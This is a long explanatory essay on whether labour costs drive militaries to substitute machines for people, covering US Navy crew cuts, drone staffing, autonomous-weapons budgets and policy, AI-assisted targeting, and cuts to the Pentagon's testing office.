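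Other scholars doubt that voters have this much influence. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016), David Lake points out that the economic theory Caverley starts from has found little support outside defence. Sales and payroll taxes fall on poorer people too, and the rich can influence policy through campaign donations and the media. Elizabeth Saunders notes that most voters pay little attention to foreign policy and often take their opinions from politicians. She adds that President Kennedy wanted to rely less on firepower in Vietnam than his successor did, and that the military resisted him. If so, the heavy use of equipment there may have come from the army's own preferences.

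Caverley's theory predicts the opposite of what fiscal pressure should produce. If countries buy machines to save money, they should do it when budgets are tight. In Caverley's account, voters support machines because someone else pays for them, and defence spending goes up. Voters mostly want to avoid the risk of dying in a war, which doesn't appear in a defence budget. That would also help explain why British forces reacted so little to military pay.

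A country can also end up with more equipment per soldier without buying any. *The Army You Have* (Sechser and Saunders, 2010) studied why some armies were more mechanised than others between 1979 and 2001. If an army with 1,000 tanks and 100,000 soldiers dismisses 20,000 soldiers, it goes from 10 tanks per thousand soldiers to 12.5 and looks more mechanised, although no tank has replaced anybody. Something similar can happen when governments cut budgets. In 2014 the Pentagon proposed a much smaller army. *The new defense budget may change less than you think* (Saunders and Sechser, 2014) said this army would be ready for a conventional war but too small for long occupations like those in Iraq and Afghanistan. The proposal saved money mainly by giving up such occupations.

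### Fewer people on board

Military aircraft are a clearer example of machines taking over jobs. An American B-29 bomber in the Second World War usually had a crew of eleven. The B-52, which entered service in the 1950s, had six until the air force removed the gunner in 1991. The B-2, which entered service in the 1990s, has two.

Transport aircraft changed in the same way. The older C-130H needs two pilots, a navigator, a flight engineer and a loadmaster, who looks after the cargo. The newer C-130J needs only two pilots and a loadmaster, because satellite navigation replaced the navigator and computers monitor the engines and other systems that the flight engineer used to watch. The US Air Force lists lower staffing needs and running costs among the C-130J's advantages, so saving on people was at least one reason for the new model.

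Part of the flight engineer's job was to check a machine. Sensors and software made some of this checking almost free, contrary to what Baumol expected of inspection. This worked because engineers know what a healthy engine's temperature and pressure should be, so a computer can compare the readings with known limits. It is much harder to measure whether a benefit decision was fair.

It's hard to tell whether expensive soldiers or cheap electronics did more to shrink crews. Air forces could replace navigators because reliable navigation equipment became small and affordable, and they would have had reason to install it even if pay had not risen. Removing people also saves weight and space, which matters more on an aircraft than in an office.

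### The staff behind an unmanned aircraft

Remotely piloted aircraft seem like the natural next step, since nobody is on board. UK government slides on defence economics use the choice between drones and crewed combat aircraft as an example of substitution.

But the US Air Force said in 2011 that it needed about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. The larger Global Hawk surveillance drone needed about 300. A mission by an F-16 fighter, which has a pilot on board, took fewer than 100.

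A pilot and a sensor operator control a Predator from a station that may be thousands of miles away. The drone can fly for far longer than they can stay awake, so crews work in shifts. Filling one seat day and night takes more than four people on forty-hour weeks, before counting leave and training. Another team launches and lands the aircraft near the war zone, and mechanics keep several aircraft ready so that one can replace another. The largest new demand for staff comes from the video, because the drone collects far more information than a fighter pilot could, and intelligence analysts have to watch and interpret it.

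The comparison with the F-16 is unfair, however, because a fighter mission typically lasts a few hours, and the air force would need many of them to watch one place for a whole day. Per hour of surveillance, the Predator may well need fewer people. The air force used this advantage to watch many more places for much longer, so it needed more drone crews and analysts. By 2015 it was so short of crews that it planned to cut its daily drone patrols from 65 to 60.

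Suppliers can also keep an aircraft flying when the air force no longer wants it. Christopher Coyne, another reviewer of Caverley's book, describes how Northrop Grumman used lobbyists and political connections to keep one version of the Global Hawk in production and use, although the aircraft had flaws and people in the air force had suggested dropping it. The cost of pilots does not explain that purchase.

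### Contractors instead of machines

Armed forces can also employ fewer soldiers by paying civilians to do the work. At the height of the Gulf War in 1991, the United States had about one contractor for every 59 people in uniform, according to MacDonald. By September 2009 it had 87 contractors for every 100 service members in Iraq and 163 for every 100 in Afghanistan. This was partly because of cost and partly because contractors didn't count towards official limits on troop numbers.

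RAND had recommended more civilian contract work because the cost of military labour had risen faster than that of civilian labour. But MacDonald cites a study of the American military in the 1970s, which found that replacing a soldier with a civilian employee raised the cost in 40% of cases. He himself estimated that Britain's defence ministry could hardly substitute either civilians or equipment for soldiers.

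The claim that expensive labour leads states to replace people with machines is therefore only partly true of armed forces before AI. Governments replaced soldiers to save money when the alternative was a mass army, as Eisenhower did, and air forces removed crew members when electronics could do their jobs cheaply. There is much less evidence that a steady rise in the cost of each soldier had this effect. When money was short, Britain mostly cut soldier numbers across the board, and the United States also gave up tasks or hired contractors. The most dramatic change was the use of drones, which took pilots out of the cockpit. This allowed the air force to fly longer patrols and kept pilots out of danger, but a person still controlled every aircraft and each patrol needed a large staff.

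## What happened when the US Navy cut crews to save money?

In the early 2000s the US Navy sent its warships to sea with fewer sailors to save money. Air forces had reduced crews mainly by buying new aircraft, but the Navy did it on ships it already owned, with little new equipment. The results are unusually well documented because auditors and researchers have studied them for more than twenty years.

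### Why the Navy chose crews

A ship's crew is the largest single cost over the ship's life, according to *Military Personnel* (2003), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO estimated that buying a ship takes about 30% of the lifetime cost and running it about 65%, with people accounting for roughly half of the running costs. By that estimate, the Navy spends slightly more on a ship's crew than on buying the ship.

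The Navy also needed money for new ships. It wanted a fleet of 375, but its planned rate of purchases would sustain only about 259. But captains had little reason to manage with fewer sailors. GlobalSecurity.org's *Reduced Manning* describes a common view in the fleet that sailors were free, because the commanders who used them did not pay for them.

### Optimal manning

The Navy called its programme "optimal manning". A 1999 strategy paper defined this as giving each ship exactly the people it needed, and stressed that it did not mean as few as possible. Designers were supposed to plan each ship for a small crew from the start, and the Navy was supposed to keep every post filled with a fully trained sailor.

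The ships that lost sailors met neither condition. They had been built for larger crews, and *Impact of Manning and Infrastructure Initiatives on the Surface Navy* (Rodney, Bowes and colleagues, 2009) found that the Navy filled only 65% to 70% of its shipboard needs for specialist qualifications.

The main trial ran on the destroyer USS Milius from June 2001 to October 2002. The Navy asked the crew how to simplify every part of life on board, and most of the suggestions were cheap changes to rules, procedures and technology. In normal conditions at sea, the Navy also stopped posting lookouts on the port and starboard sides and combined several watch positions into one. The ship performed satisfactorily with 235 enlisted sailors, compared with about 290 on the average destroyer. The trial showed that a smaller crew could operate the ship, but sixteen months was probably too short to show how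 the ship would age with fewer people maintaining it.

An earlier experiment on the cruiser USS Yorktown relied more on new equipment. The captain's team cut the underway watch from 140 people to 77 before any new technology arrived. The Navy then added $5.8 million of equipment and reduced the crew by up to a quarter. The remaining sailors had more work than before, partly because they had to learn the new systems.

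The Navy also expected to save labour by moving work ashore. It planned to replace 2,313 pay and personnel clerks on 165 ships with 1,517 civilians on land, and expected this to save $427 million. Rodney and colleagues found that the new shore offices were slow. The Navy was also cutting the shore workshops that helped ships with repairs, so some maintenance moved from land to the crews.

In 2003 the Navy also replaced a six-month course for new officers with a set of computer discs, which saved about $50 million a year. Leaders on 11 ships told GAO that sailors and officers taught by computer needed more training once they came aboard, and that the smaller crews had fewer people to give it.

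### Changing the formula

The Navy calculates how many sailors a ship requires by estimating the work on board and dividing it by the hours each sailor can work in a week. It then decides how many of those posts it can pay for, and then how many it can fill. The budget is not meant to affect the required number.

In February 2002 the Navy raised the standard working week in this formula from 67 hours to 70. A destroyer that required 324 sailors at 67 hours would require 310 at 70 hours for the same work. The Navy also cut an allowance for preparing jobs and clearing up afterwards from 30% to 15%, and a general productivity allowance from 20% to between 2% and 8%.

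GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) found no proper analysis behind these changes. Navy officials told the auditors that the aim was to reduce the required crew to the number of posts the Navy already funded. They argued that the old formula overstated the need, since cruisers and destroyers had always sailed with smaller crews than it required. That is reasonable, but a ship can sail for years without enough people to maintain it. The officials also cited a 2001 study, which covered a single ship and warned against using its results to lengthen the working week on others.

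The Navy's own auditors criticised the changes in 2005, within three years of their introduction. Navy officials replied that they had requested money for a proper study in 2006, but in 2010 GAO found no sign that anyone had carried it out, and the Navy kept the formula.

The calculation also left out work in port, because the Navy assumed ships were busier at sea. Crews told GAO that port work was growing, mainly because of stricter anti-terrorism guard duty and the cuts to the shore workshops.

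### Crews, costs and working hours

Between 2001 and 2009, the number of enlisted sailors on an average cruiser fell from 342 to 291, and on an average destroyer from 290 to 240. The required numbers fell further, from 383 to 301 on cruisers and from 324 to 259 on destroyers, which made the ships look better staffed. The average destroyer was 34 sailors short of its requirement in 2001 and only 19 short in 2009, although it had 50 fewer enlisted sailors.

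In 2010, GAO's auditors didn't find a clear decline in the condition of the ships. Inspectors had judged one cruiser or destroyer unfit for sustained combat between 2003 and 2007, and six in the next two years, but they examined too few ships each year to establish a trend. There was no trend in serious accidents either. The inspections may also have made the ships look better than they were, because crews said they could no longer prepare for them alone and sailors from other ships and from shore came to help. Rodney and colleagues looked at other measures and found more reports of broken equipment and a longer list of unfinished maintenance.

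The costs became clearer in GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017), which used data from 2000 to 2015 and interviews with officials and crews. Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*, gave senators the average change in yearly costs per ship from the start of optimal manning to 2015, in millions of 2015 dollars:

| Type of ship | Crew costs | Maintenance costs | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | −0.7 | +12.7 | +12.0 |
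| Destroyers | −0.6 | +9.3 | +8.7 |
| Amphibious assault ships | −10.8 | +14.7 | +3.9 |
| Dock landing ships | +0.8 | +8.8 | +9.6 |
| Aircraft carriers | −14.6 | +41.0 | +26.4 |

The Navy's programme to cut crews saved very little on cruisers and destroyers. By 2015 the Navy had put some of the sailors back, and the cost per sailor had risen since the programme began.

Pendleton, who directed GAO's work on the subject, told the senators that smaller crews had let the ships deteriorate and that this had contributed to costs that exceeded the savings. GAO's report was more cautious. Navy officials had blamed the rise in maintenance costs on smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, and the auditors did not work out how much each had contributed.

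Crew cuts may not have been the main cause of the rise in maintenance costs. According to Rodney and colleagues, destroyers lost between 21% and 23% of their enlisted sailors from 2002 to 2009, while dock landing ships, which carry landing craft, lost only 6% or 7%. Yet yearly maintenance costs rose by about $9 million on both. The comparison is rough because the ships differ in design and age, but if missing sailors explained most of the increase, one would expect a bigger difference. The safer conclusion is that the programme failed to make ships cheaper to run and probably caused some of the extra maintenance.

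A 2014 Navy study found that sailors at sea were on duty 108 hours a week, compared with the 81 that the Navy's formula allowed for. They spent 90 of those hours on productive work, 20 more than the formula assumed. That left 60 hours a week, or about eight and a half a day, for sleep, meals and everything else.

Richard Spencer, then Navy secretary, objected that the sailors had reported their own hours, and he thought they had counted meals as work (*SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors*, 2017). But after its own thorough study in 2018, the Navy changed the formula, and the new version required larger crews.

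### Ships designed for small crews

The Navy was also planning ships designed for small crews, as the 1999 strategy had recommended. The most ambitious was a destroyer that became the Zumwalt class. The Navy wanted its crew to be 60% to 70% smaller than those of earlier destroyers. GAO estimated in 2003 that this could save $18 billion over the lives of 32 ships, but the Navy built only three.

A Zumwalt has a crew of about 140, compared with roughly 300 on the Navy's other destroyers and cruisers, according to *Reduced Manning*. The crew is smaller partly because of automation and partly because people on shore do maintenance that sailors would normally do. The ship is also much more complicated, and its higher expected maintenance costs largely cancel the savings from the smaller crew.

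The Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters, had a planned core crew of about 40, not counting the specialists who come aboard with its helicopters and mission equipment. The Navy later raised this to about 50. In GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), Pendleton explained that crews tend to grow as the Navy becomes familiar with a new ship. Planners have to estimate the work before anyone has maintained the ship for long, and they may add weapons later. The Navy planned about 225 people for its earlier DD 963 destroyers and ended up with 325 to 350 after adding weapons and finding that maintenance and training needed more people.

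A ship designed for a small crew also operates poorly when some of that crew is missing. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford was designed for about 4,500 people, including its air wing, compared with 5,200 on the older Nimitz class. But a Nimitz usually sails with only 85% of its people, or about 4,400, while an analysis for the Ford found that staffing it at 85% compromised its operations. In practice, the Ford may therefore need slightly more people than a Nimitz. It may also lack the space for many more if the crew estimates are too low.

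### The collisions of 2017

On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a cargo ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. On 21 August the USS John S. McCain, another destroyer based in Japan, collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten died (The Washington Times, 2021). GAO had warned about overworked crews only weeks before the first collision, but the investigations found several causes, and only some had much to do with crew size.

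Of the factors in the collisions, fatigue has the closest connection to the crew cuts. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) reports that the Navy and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, both found that fatigue contributed to the collisions. Sailors on watch on both bridges had slept little or not at all the night before. A larger crew can share the watches among more people, but captains also decide when sailors sleep, and the Navy had no programme to ensure that sailors slept.

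Poor training had more to do with how the Navy used its ships than with the crew cuts. Destroyers and cruisers based in the United States spent 26% of their planned schedule on training, while those based in Japan had no time set aside for it. By June 2017, 37% of the Japan-based crews' warfare certificates had expired, up from 7% in early 2015. The Navy had kept about 100 ships deployed overseas while its fleet shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 277, so each ship had to spend more time at sea. Doing the same job with a smaller fleet is also a form of budget pressure, but it would have reduced the time for training even without the crew cuts.

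The McCain's steering controls were a separate problem. Shortly before the collision, the captain ordered the helmsman to hand control of the ship's speed to a colleague. The sailors accidentally transferred the steering as well on their touch screens, and the helmsman thought it had failed. The crew then slowed one propeller but not the other, which turned the ship towards the tanker. The Safety Board found that the steering system was running in a backup mode that allowed one station to take control from another unintentionally. It mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. A larger crew with the same training could have made the same mistake.

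According to the Navy's investigation of the Fitzgerald collision, the destroyer had a lookout only on its port side, and the cargo ship approached from starboard. The Navy had dropped the separate side lookouts as part of its optimal manning crew cuts, though it is unclear whether that change still applied in 2017.

The size of the shortage in 2017 depends on the measure. The Navy had begun restoring crews seven years earlier, and by 2016 it had only 792 empty posts at sea, down from 14,095 in 2012, according to USNI News' *Navy Needs to Fill About 9,000 At-Sea Billets*. The Navy mostly compared its crews with the posts it had funded. GAO compared them with the posts that ships required and found crews 8% short in October 2016, and that requirement still assumed a 70-hour week. GAO's report on the Navy's crewing data, *Navy Readiness* (2024), states that crew shortages contributed to the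 collisions. That seems right about overwork, but nobody has shown that crews as large as those of 2001 would have avoided either collision.

### Putting the sailors back

The Navy concluded in 2010 that optimal manning had harmed its ships, and GAO treats the programme as having ended in 2012. But the Navy kept the formula for crew requirements until January 2019, almost 17 years after the first change to it, when it revised the working week and began counting work in port. The new calculation raised the requirement by 32 sailors, about 10%, for a destroyer and by 23 for an amphibious transport ship.

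The average shortage of enlisted sailors on surface ships grew from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020, partly because the Navy had raised its crew requirements without assigning enough sailors to meet them. GAO also surveyed officers about their latest deployment and estimated that 67% had slept five hours a day or less.

In late 2023 the Navy had 70,705 enlisted sailors for 84,379 required posts on its ships and submarines, a shortage of 16% (SOFX's *Navy Faces Critical Sailor Shortages Hindering Ship Maintenance and Readiness*). GAO surveyed the seconds-in-command of 232 ships for *Navy Readiness* (September 2024), a report on maintenance by sailors. Of those who answered, 63% said the size of their crew made it moderately to extremely difficult to finish repairs at sea.

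By then the Navy mainly struggled to find and train people. It missed its recruiting goals in 2023 but beat its 2025 goal by nearly 3,500. Even so, it had 20,683 empty posts at sea in December 2025, about four-fifths of them for the most junior sailors. An official told USNI News that the problem would probably last another two or three years because of training delays. In April 2026 the Navy's personnel chief predicted in *Military Department Personnel Chiefs* (Czerewko, 2026) that shortages in operational units would fall by 30% by the end of September.

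The Navy's data may also understate the shortage. GAO found in 2024 that the Navy counted some junior sailors as filling senior posts, and recommended that it stop. By May 2026, 10 of the report's 11 recommendations were still open.

### Two budgets

The savings and the costs of optimal manning appeared in different budgets and at different times. Sailors' pay comes from the military personnel account, and ship repairs come mostly from operation and maintenance. When the Navy abolished a post, it could plan on a smaller payroll straight away. The sailor usually stayed until the end of the posting, so the full effect on ships did not appear until 2008, according to Rodney and colleagues. Neglected maintenance took longer still to lead to repair bills, which other people had to pay.

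*Reduced Manning* reports that foreign navies had mixed results with smaller crews, and did better with ships designed for small crews than with ships whose crews were cut later. The US Navy mostly cut crews on existing ships, before it had equipment to do much of the missing sailors' work, and based part of the cut on a formula it had adjusted to fit its budget. GAO could compare the crew savings with the maintenance costs because the Navy had records of both for each class of ship. GAO published the comparison in 2017, sixteen years after the trial on the Milius began.

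## Is cost the reason armed forces now buy autonomous weapons?

The US Navy cut its crews when it lacked the money for new ships, but the American military is now turning to drones and autonomous weapons in a year of record defence spending. The administration has requested about $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, 44% more than in 2026, including $54.6 billion for drones and the software that coordinates them.

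The budget is growing, and the administration also wants about 45,000 more people on active duty. If the cost of soldiers were the main reason for delegating fighting to machines, one would expect the number of soldiers to fall and spending on machines to grow fastest when budgets are tight.

### What the Pentagon asked for and what Congress did

The $54.6 billion would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon unit that tests drones with the companies that make them and tries to get different models to work together. It received $225.9 million in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), so its budget would grow about 240-fold.

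Drone spending as a whole would grow much less than that. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covers all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so some of it probably replaces money previously budgeted in other accounts. A better guide to the growth is ExecutiveGov's figure for the request for drones and defences against them, which is more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level. Much of this would pay for drones that a person steers, not weapons that choose their own targets.

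Only $1 billion of the group's money is in the ordinary defence budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress pass spending with a simple majority in both chambers. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, told reporters the department used reconciliation for one-off increases and fast-changing technology, and because it allows more time to spend the money.

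Congress has shown little interest in the $350 billion for defence that the administration wanted through reconciliation. By August, three of the four committees that handle defence spending had backed the $1.1 trillion in ordinary funding, but none had taken up the reconciliation money, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee gave the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $1 billion. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* added $3 billion for the group and spread the money across the services.

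Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democrat on defence spending, said that Congress had run out of time for it and that he expected a final total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Republicans had also been working on a smaller bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used in the war with Iran.

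DAWG will therefore probably get a few billion dollars, many times its 2026 budget but less than a tenth of the request. The Senate bill provides $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members. Working within a fixed total, legislators funded military pay and cut the request for autonomous weapons, which is the opposite of what the cost explanation predicts.

However, the senators may have objected more to how the drones were funded than to the drones themselves. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones, among other things, needs steady yearly funding increases. It adds that almost a year after Congress approved the earlier reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

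A government can also be under fiscal pressure when a record budget is too small for what it wants to do. Rogers spoke of a "hole in the defense budget" left by operations in Venezuela and Iran, but he was describing a shortage of money for wars and munitions. About half of the request, $756.8 billion, would go to buying and developing equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The personnel accounts would get $205.1 billion.

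### Cheap weapons

Officials often talk about cost. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by October 2027. Its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The cost exchange compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other spends to stop it. A Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million, while a Shahed, the Iranian attack drone that Russia also builds, costs tens of thousands of dollars. The administration wanted $10.9 billion for Patriot interceptors through reconciliation, which would buy about 2,700 at that price. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, according to Bondar and Mande of CSIS. A defender who used a Patriot on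 each one would soon run out of interceptors, even if every shot hit.

This is a strong financial reason to buy cheap drones, but it has little to do with the cost of soldiers, and it applies even to weapons with little autonomy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, makes the same argument for a hypersonic missile that costs less than $500,000, compared with the $50 million he says the military pays for one today (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

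### A crewed and an uncrewed aircraft

A fair cost comparison between crewed and uncrewed systems has to include operators, maintenance and losses. The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) makes such a comparison between the Global Hawk surveillance drone and the P-8, a crewed patrol aircraft based on the Boeing 737.

| Cost per flying hour | Global Hawk | P-8 |
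|---|---|---|
| Running the aircraft, including operators and maintenance | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Buying it, spread over the hours it is likely to fly | $16,500 | $12,400 |
| Total | $35,200 | $42,300 |

The Global Hawk drone is 37% cheaper to run than the crewed P-8 but only 17% cheaper overall, because it crashes more often and its purchase price is spread over fewer flying hours. Not all of the saving comes from removing the crew, because the Global Hawk is also a smaller aircraft with one engine, and it can't drop torpedoes as the P-8 can.

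Autonomy itself might save little on small strike drones. Suppose a team of four American soldiers launches ten drones a day at $2,000 each. At the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $110,400 a year per soldier, the team costs about $1,210 a day, or $121 per drone. If better software let the same team launch forty a day, labour would fall to about $30 per drone, but the cost of labour and the drone together would fall by only about 4%.

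Software could save far more by making drones hit more often than by reducing spending on soldiers' pay. Many drones fail because jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. If autonomous steering raised the hit rate from 30% to 60%, the cost per hit would fall from about $7,100 to $3,500. These hit rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out training and support staff. But soldiers' pay is a small part of the total cost unless drones become extremely cheap or teams launch very few of them.

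### Speed and danger

Jamming also gives armed forces a military reason to buy autonomous weapons. Bondar and Mande call the link to the operator the critical weakness of today's drones, because most crash or drift off course without it. An army that expects heavy jamming has a reason to let its drones finish an attack alone, even if operators cost nothing.

Some tasks also leave no time for human approval. Michael told senators in May 2026 that a space-based interceptor might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. He also wanted autonomous systems to look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, where the main benefit is keeping sailors away from the mines. He cited new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran as reasons the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", but didn't mention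 personnel costs (Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*).

Danger and cost are harder to separate. On 2 April 2026, Iran shot down an American F-15E fighter, and the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to Bondar and Mande. They argue that sending robots instead makes economic and moral sense. But a government that considered only cost might not have attempted the rescue. The cost was high because the United States was willing to spend almost anything to get two people back, so it mostly reflects how much the country wants to avoid casualties.

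### Countries short of soldiers

South Korea, Japan and Ukraine are better places than the United States to look for the effect of recruit shortages. Their shortages are much clearer, and US recruiting went very well in 2025.

South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 in July 2025, according to its defence ministry. The main cause was a fall of about 30% in the number of 20-year-old men between 2019 and 2025. The ministry estimated that the forces were about 50,000 troops short. South Korea has plenty of money for defence and spends more on it than North Korea's estimated national income. It is investing in unmanned systems that fight alongside soldiers.

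Even there, cost plays some part. The government more than doubled the monthly pay of conscript sergeants between 2022 and 2025, from about 676,000 won to 1.5 million. But higher pay can't increase the number of 20-year-old men. It could attract more volunteers, including women, though other employers are competing for the same small generation.

Japan is buying drones more because it lacks people than because it lacks money. Its Self-Defense Forces had about 220,000 people for 247,000 posts in March 2025, and in the 2023 financial year they recruited only about half the number they wanted. Meanwhile, the government is raising defence spending, and its 2026 budget includes about 100 billion yen for SHIELD, a plan to defend the coast with large numbers of aerial, surface and underwater drones.

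Ukraine lacks both. The government lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024, and President Volodymyr Zelensky put the country's forces at 880,000 in January 2025. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, three times as many as the year before. Drones now fly about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to Bondar and Mande. They became so important partly because Ukraine was short of artillery shells and could build drones itself.

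These three countries have stronger reasons than the United States to reduce the number of soldiers they need, yet their drones have replaced fewer soldiers than one might expect. A typical strike in Ukraine still takes three to six people. South Korea announced in September 2025 that it would train 500,000 "drone warriors", more people than it has in uniform at any one time. For now, drones mostly let each soldier do more damage from further away. Software that let one person direct many drones would reduce the number of people needed, and a country short of soldiers has a strong reason to want it even if it would barely reduce costs.

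### What American policy requires of people

American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations.

Judgement in this sense requires much less than control of the weapon. A person must decide how, when, where and why to use it, and must judge that its use would comply with the law of war and the military's own safety rules. After that, the weapon can operate alone. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the requirement does not mean a human is in the loop. An officer who sends a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley over the next hour could meet the requirement without seeing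 any of the tanks.

The rest of the directive concerns institutional oversight. The Congressional Research Service lists these main requirements in the 2023 version:

- **Testing.** The weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the department must test it again.
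- **Senior review.** Three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".
- **Training.** Operators and commanders must have the training and instructions they need to understand what the weapon can and can't do.

Since the 2026 defence policy act, the Pentagon has also had to tell Congress about any waiver. The senior review may apply less often than the rules suggest. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. This could mean that the military had built no weapons that needed it, or that it read the rules narrowly.

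The directive also covers only weapon systems. It excludes unarmed drones and may exclude software that only recommends targets.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders an update to the directive and requires the Pentagon to review it every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put parts of the directive into law. Its draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The military would have to keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. The draft would also ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not its use in nuclear targeting. It would still direct the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

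### Faster targeting

AI has probably changed how armed forces choose targets more than it has changed their weapons. Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) describes an American targeting officer who could approve up to 80 targets an hour with the Maven Smart System, compared with 30 without it.

Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in a series of exercises. The corps found that about 20 people could match the targeting work of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the strongest evidence that AI can replace military labour on a large scale, and it concerns the kind of work that required so many analysts in the earlier drone patrols. But an exercise is much easier than a war, and the unit in Iraq had far older computers and communications.

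The shortest review times come from Gaza. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts independently examined each target under its rules.

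Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the provisions of the Senate draft described by the Arms Control Association set a minimum time for a decision. A military can therefore keep a person in charge of every strike while cutting the time that person has to decide from minutes to seconds. Officials want faster targeting mainly to hit the enemy before it moves or shoots, and they would want it even if analysts cost nothing. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, told the May hearing that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

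### Halving the testing office

Cost was an explicit reason for one cut affecting the people who check weapons. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge, independently of the army, navy and air force, whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The services run the tests, and the office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress.

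In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He put the saving at more than $300 million a year. Most of that can't have come from salaries, because 48 posts would cost only about $12 million even at $250,000 each. The rest must have come from contractors and other spending on testing.

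Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that slowed the delivery of weapons. So the Pentagon wanted speed as well as savings. This argument has some merit, since the services already test their own weapons, and a second layer of review takes time that soldiers at war may not have.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that such a small office might be unable to oversee important programmes properly. The services are also a poor substitute for an independent tester, because they want the weapons they test to succeed. CNN reported that officials were also motivated by concern about the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence programme, which, if true, would make the savings partly an excuse.

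The department was not short of money. The $300 million is about 0.02% of the 2027 request, and less than 0.6% of what the Pentagon wanted for DAWG. In a single sentence, Hegseth urged senators to fund a defence budget in full and to support the savings found with DOGE, the cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk. So a savings target can weaken oversight even when the total budget is growing.

AI makes the office's work harder. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, an area in which the office was building expertise. Testers can't try every situation such a system might meet, and Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when learning changes how it operates. A military that updates its drones every few weeks will therefore need far more testing than one that buys the same missile for twenty years.

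The 2027 request would cut the office's budget by another two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. But the Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against a capable enemy.

It is hard to say how much the cuts have harmed AI testing so far. An undertested weapon looks the same as any other until it fails, much as the Navy's ships seemed fine for years after the crew cuts. The Senate draft would help by creating a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But its passage through Congress is uncertain, and the House version is less detailed, according to the Arms Control Association.

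## Did rising clerical costs automate the civil service before AI?

If cost disease holds for government offices, clerks should become more expensive for the same reason as soldiers. Clerks are a cleaner test of whether rising labour costs make governments buy machines, because militaries also buy machines for their speed and to keep soldiers out of danger. In the century before AI, the US government mechanised three large clerical jobs: counting the census, sorting the mail and processing Social Security claims.

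### Counting the census

The US Constitution requires a census every ten years to determine how many seats each state has in Congress. Clerks took seven years to tabulate the 1880 census by hand, and policymakers worried that the 1890 count would still be under way in 1900, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Herman Hollerith’s Tabulating Machine*.

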